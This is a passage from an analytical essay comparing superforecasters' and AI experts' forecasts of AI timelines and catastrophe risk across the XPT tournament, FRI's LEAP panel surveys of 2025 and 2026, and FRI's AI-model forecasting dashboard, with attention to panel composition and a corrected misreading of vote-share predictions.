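The weakest step in the last two rows is the assumption that whoever is right about benchmarks is also right about extinction. To predict a MATH score, a forecaster has to know how quickly systems will improve, but to predict extinction, they also have to judge whether those systems would try to harm people, whether they could, and how governments would respond. A superforecaster who now accepts that AI is moving fast can still think that killing everyone would be extremely hard.

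In FRI's survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%, assuming AGI by 2070. The AI experts in the survey had put the risk at 2% in the tournament, without that assumption. So even if the benchmark results convinced superforecasters that AGI would certainly arrive by 2070, we would expect their estimates to rise severalfold but remain below the experts'.

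The experts also underestimated AI progress, so if faster progress means more danger, their 3% estimate of extinction risk may be too low as well. Both groups could raise their estimates by the same factor, which would leave the ratio between them unchanged.

It's also unclear how well results on benchmarks represent AI forecasting in general. Open Philanthropy looked at an AI forecasting tournament on Metaculus, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but showed no bias across all the AI questions. The true answers didn't bunch near the top percentiles of the forecasts, as they would have if forecasters had been too cautious about AI in general. Forecasters don't always underestimate progress on benchmarks, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems,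 and a result of 40.7%, though the forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low.

The four results are decent evidence that the superforecasters' timelines were too long, because someone who underestimates the next few years of progress probably puts later milestones too late as well. They are much weaker evidence about extinction risk. The AI experts' lead may also rest on only a few people, since between five and nine of them answered the tournament's timeline questions.

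### The questions that come due in 2030

The next large set of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute will also look at US spending on computer research and development, the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services, and the share of people in rich countries who have or want a job. The climate questions cover global temperature, solar and wind power, and, again, hydrogen and carbon capture. Other questions cover nuclear weapons and public health emergencies. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030.

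The Bostrom question could be very informative, but only if the answer is yes. The experts' median would then have given the correct answer nine times the probability that the superforecasters' median did (9% against 1%). If the answer is no, the superforecasters' median will have given it only about 1.09 times the probability that the experts' did (99% against 91%).

Surviving to 2030 will provide almost no evidence about which group was right. Superforecasters gave extinction from AI by then a 0.0001% chance and the experts gave it 0.02%, so if it doesn't happen, the superforecasters will have given the correct outcome a probability only about 1.0002 times as high as the experts did. For AI catastrophe by 2030, the ratio is about 1.003.

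The economic questions may be useful because the groups disagreed in 2022 about what AGI would do to the economy as well as when it would arrive, and test scores can't settle the disagreement about economic effects. If AI has become far more capable by 2030 but employment and the software industry's share of GDP have barely moved, that would give some support to people who expected slow effects. Large changes would favour the experts' view. FRI also plans to check whether people who forecast well over two or three years still do so over five to eight, and whether those who succeed at the longer range have different views about extinction.

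Advanced AI, which superforecasters expected in 2060 and AI experts in 2046, could arrive at any time. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute still listed the question as unresolved. Language models have very probably met two of the four criteria that Hadshar lists, broad knowledge and interview-level programming. MMLU tests the first almost directly, and AI scored much higher on it than the tournament's participants expected.

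The benchmark results are less informative about the other two tests. Epoch AI records a score of 72.6% for the end of 2025 on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. But a system that can operate a computer might still reveal that it is a machine during two hours of questioning by a judge trying to detect one, or need more than 100 hours of play to learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. If nobody runs all four tests on one system, the question could also stay open for years after a system capable of passing them exists.

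## 2025 and 2026: whether risk estimates rose as timelines shortened

If people fear AI mainly because they expect it soon, those who come to expect it sooner should also become more worried. Researchers can test this before 2030, but they have to ask the same people about both AI's timing and its danger more than once. In June 2025 FRI began a survey that could do this, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). About once a month, experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer five or six forecasting questions.

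### Who is on the panel

The XPT's organisers found their experts through an open call and their own contacts. For LEAP, FRI first drew up lists of people whom policymakers would be likely to consult (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The lists covered highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. The first three surveys included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

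The 339 experts far outnumber the 30 or so AI experts who answered the XPT's risk questions, but they are a broader group, and 55% of them are economists or policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four professions' forecasts, so the mix of professions may not matter much for questions about AI progress.

The experts are still volunteers. Of the 4,013 people on the four lists, 280 (about 7%) completed at least one survey. Others joined through recommendations and similar routes. Because FRI started from lists, it can compare the people who answered with the people it invited. About 28% of the respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and only 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18%. FRI corrects for this by giving less weight to answers from overrepresented groups. The correction barely changed the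 early results, but those surveys were mostly about AI's progress and adoption, and ties to effective altruism could matter more for forecasts of catastrophe.

LEAP also requires much less work from participants than the XPT did, and it has no team debates. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, while people typically spent dozens of hours on the XPT. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and FRI adds prizes for accuracy. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% from the first survey to the second, then by 4% from the second to the third.

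### AGI by about 2050

In its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, FRI asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when that would happen if it did. AGI here meant a system on sale to the public that meets two conditions:

1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
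2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

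These years assume that the panel agrees by 2100. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%), which reaches 50% only around 2057. The superforecasters' forecasts imply about a 40% chance by 2047.

In the XPT's question about Bostrom, superforecasters gave AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050 and the AI experts gave it 46%. The superforecasters' estimate has since roughly doubled, while the experts' has changed little. The gap in dates has also closed. In 2022 the superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the AI experts', and in 2026 their date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'.

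We can't tell from this how many years anyone's timeline moved, because the three questions set different standards. For instance, LEAP doesn't require a system to play an old Atari game, and the XPT had no limit on cost. The change in the gap between the two groups is more reliable than the change in the dates, because both groups answered the same question each time.

A forecast date can also move later without any new information, if forecasters keep placing AGI the same number of years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a drop in AI researchers' median date from 2061 in an earlier survey to 2047 in one from 2023. The review leaves open whether researchers were responding to progress or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The experts' answers to FRI fit the habit well. The XPT's AI experts placed advanced AI 24 years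 away in 2022, and LEAP's experts placed AGI 24 years away in 2026. The superforecasters' estimate fell from 38 years to 21, much more than the passage of four years would explain.

Superforecasters also expected faster progress than experts or the public on METR's measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. They expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

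### The question FRI asked twice

The eighth survey repeated one question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panellists divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

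FRI reports the change among people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

| Average expected level in 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved in nine months, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose a technology of the decade as the most likely outcome, but by 2026 they most often chose a technology of the century.

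Because the same people answered twice, this is evidence that forecasters changed their minds. The changes were modest, though, and went in both directions. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Some of these larger changes are probably noise, since few people remember what they wrote nine months earlier.

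The scale also doesn't directly measure timelines or risk. Someone could give a higher level because they now expect AGI before 2040, expect companies to adopt existing systems faster, or think AI may kill a lot of people. The scale comes closest to measuring timelines, because the year is fixed and faster progress leaves more time for large effects before then.

### Whose forecasts were too slow

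The panellists had good reason to raise their forecasts. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters and experts had also underestimated AI progress in the XPT questions that FRI scored in 2025, with the superforecasters further off.

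Some of the misses were large. LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. The median expert also gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd, although formal validation could take several years. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July.

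Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, also underestimated the pace of progress, forecasting 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. One reason Todd gives for the underestimates is that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so many forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasters did better on the economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

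This is less formal than FRI's scoring, and Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, but it helps explain how superforecasters, whose past forecasts had been the slowest, could give slightly earlier dates than the experts by the spring of 2026. They had been further off and made the larger correction. The economic record is a reason not to change risk estimates along with timelines, because someone can accept that AI solves problems faster than they expected and still think its effects on the world will come slowly.

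### The chance of an AI catastrophe

In the ninth survey, in May and June 2026, FRI asked whether AI would directly cause the deaths of over a tenth of humanity within five years. This is very close to the XPT's definition of an AI catastrophe but much broader than its extinction question, so we can't compare the new figures with the 2022 extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

Panellists also gave forecasts for two imagined futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for each future, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their medians without assuming either future.

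| AI catastrophe | No assumption | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 5% | 2% | 10% |

The XPT's AI experts had given 0.35% for 2030, 5% for 2050 and 12% for 2100. The new medians are about the same for 2030 and less than half as high for 2050 and 2100, after four years of faster AI progress than almost anyone had forecast.

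The estimate for 2030 has arguably risen once it is adjusted for the time remaining. The October 2022 estimate of 0.35% covered a little over eight years, or about 0.04% a year. The June 2026 estimate of 0.3% covered about four and a half years, or 0.07% a year. The same adjustment makes little difference for 2050 and almost none for 2100.

FRI's summary of the ninth survey doesn't include the superforecasters' medians for catastrophe, so it can't show whether the gap on this question has narrowed. It does include forecasts for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters put the probability at 70%, experts at 62% and the public at 35%. Superforecasters and experts both thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of happening by 2035.

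So the superforecasters were no longer the less worried group on every question about harm from AI. But a power grid failure could kill 50 people, whereas 10% of humanity is over 800 million. People can worry about lesser harms and still think the worst ones very unlikely, as the sceptics in the 2023 debate did, so a high forecast for the smaller disaster is little evidence of what superforecasters think about the larger one.

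### Comparing panels with different members

The fall from 12% to 5% in the estimated risk by 2100 doesn't show that any expert became less worried, because a change in who is surveyed can also lower the median. Suppose a researcher surveys five AI safety specialists in 2022, and they put the risk at 4%, 8%, 12%, 20% and 40%. Five economists who weren't surveyed would have said 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 4% and 6%. By 2026, all ten have raised their estimates by half. If the researcher now surveys only the economists, the reported median drops from 12% to 4.5%.

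Something like this may have happened between the XPT and LEAP. Many of the XPT's experts had ties to effective altruism, while LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers. Even when LEAP's experts assumed that AI would match or surpass the best humans by 2030, their median for 2100 was 10%, below what the XPT's AI experts had given without that assumption. It would be odd for one group to become that much less worried while AI kept beating its forecasts, so most of the drop seems more likely to come from a difference in who answered.

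Comparisons between the two projects' superforecasters are somewhat safer. FRI recruited LEAP's superforecasters through Good Judgment, which keeps a fairly small list of people with strong records, and some of them may have taken part in the XPT. The rise in their AGI forecasts therefore more plausibly reflects a change of mind. But FRI hasn't matched people's answers across the two projects, and the roughly 60 superforecasters who volunteered for LEAP could still differ from the XPT's 89.

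Comparing two panels with different members can show whether the typical answer changed among the kind of people they recruited, but not how many individuals changed their minds or whether those who changed their timelines also changed their risk estimates. Researchers have to ask the same people again to find that out, as FRI did with the question about AI's effects by 2040.

### How much faster progress adds to the risk

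The forecasts for slow and rapid progress come closer to linking timing with risk, because the same experts answered for both. Their median risk estimate is about 12 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2030, and 5 times as high for the two later dates. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could kill 10% of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

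The fivefold difference shows a strong link, but it compares two extremes. An expert who holds the median views and becomes certain of rapid progress would only double their estimate of the risk by 2100, from 5% to 10%. Most changes of mind are smaller. Suppose an expert thinks only the two futures are possible, and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40%. Using the medians in the table, their estimate of the risk by 2100 rises from 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%) to 5.2%. Doubling the chance of rapid progress raises the estimate by less than half, because the estimate already included much of the risk.

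The median expert also attributed about 67% of this century's total catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. FRI calculated these shares by dividing each person's forecast for an AI catastrophe by their forecast for a catastrophe from any cause.

This calculation shows that FRI can combine one person's answers to different questions, but its summaries of the eighth and ninth surveys don't report whether panellists who expected AGI sooner gave higher risks of catastrophe, or whether people who had raised their forecasts of AI's effects since 2025 were more worried than those who hadn't. LEAP is large enough to answer both questions. Of the 264 people who took part in both the first and the eighth surveys, at least about 200 must have been experts. With 200 people, a correlation of only 0.14 is statistically significant, while the XPT's small samples required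 a much stronger one.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

To turn the forecasts for slow and rapid progress into an overall risk, we need to know how likely the experts think each future is. The first LEAP report seemed to provide these probabilities. In the version FRI released in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

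FRI had asked respondents to predict what percentage of LEAP's panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" best described AI progress. The 23% was therefore a predicted share of votes rather than a probability. For comparison, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

The probability an expert gives to rapid progress can be far from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". Suppose Maria gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. Her best prediction of the share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 23%. Her answer matches the average expert's, even though she thinks rapid progress is less than half as likely as the report implied.

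Readers noticed the mistake within days, and FRI corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. FRI had a good reason to ask about panellists' choices, because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but FRI can count the panel's votes and reward accurate answers. Even after the correction, it is unclear what respondents meant. At least one superforecaster on the panel had read the question as asking for a probability, and others probably did too.

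The mistake doesn't affect the later forecasts of catastrophe, which didn't use the 23%. The AGI question in the eighth survey also depended on the panel's future opinion, but FRI asked for the probability that a majority would agree, so the 80% is a probability.

### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. Each week, every model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation (FRI, 2026). The first version used four models from OpenAI and Anthropic and reported the median of their forecasts.

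On 10 September the models' forecasts for the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. All three were higher than the LEAP experts' forecasts, and the 2050 figure was about three times as high. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 varied widely, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

FRI also has the models forecast how the risk would change if AI advanced faster or slower than they predict. Each model first forecasts the best score that any AI will have in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It then forecasts the risk of catastrophe assuming a higher or lower score. FRI reports that when the models assumed a score they had given only a one-in-four chance of being beaten, their forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise a forecast of 0.47% to about 0.67%.

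The models' estimates moved in the same direction as those of the LEAP experts, whose median for 2030 more than tripled when they assumed rapid progress. The models' estimates rose by a smaller factor, which makes sense because six months of somewhat fast progress is a much milder assumption than AI surpassing the best humans by 2030. But the agreement may not be independent evidence, because the models were trained on human writing about AI risk and can find FRI's reports when they search.

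AI models have become very good at ordinary forecasting questions, and one matched superforecasters on FRI's benchmark in July 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the areas where researchers still need to find out whether that success carries over. Conditional forecasts are hard to check because only one of the imagined futures happens. By March 2027 we'll know how far AI has advanced on the index, but reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would give us almost no evidence about whether 1.42 was the right factor.
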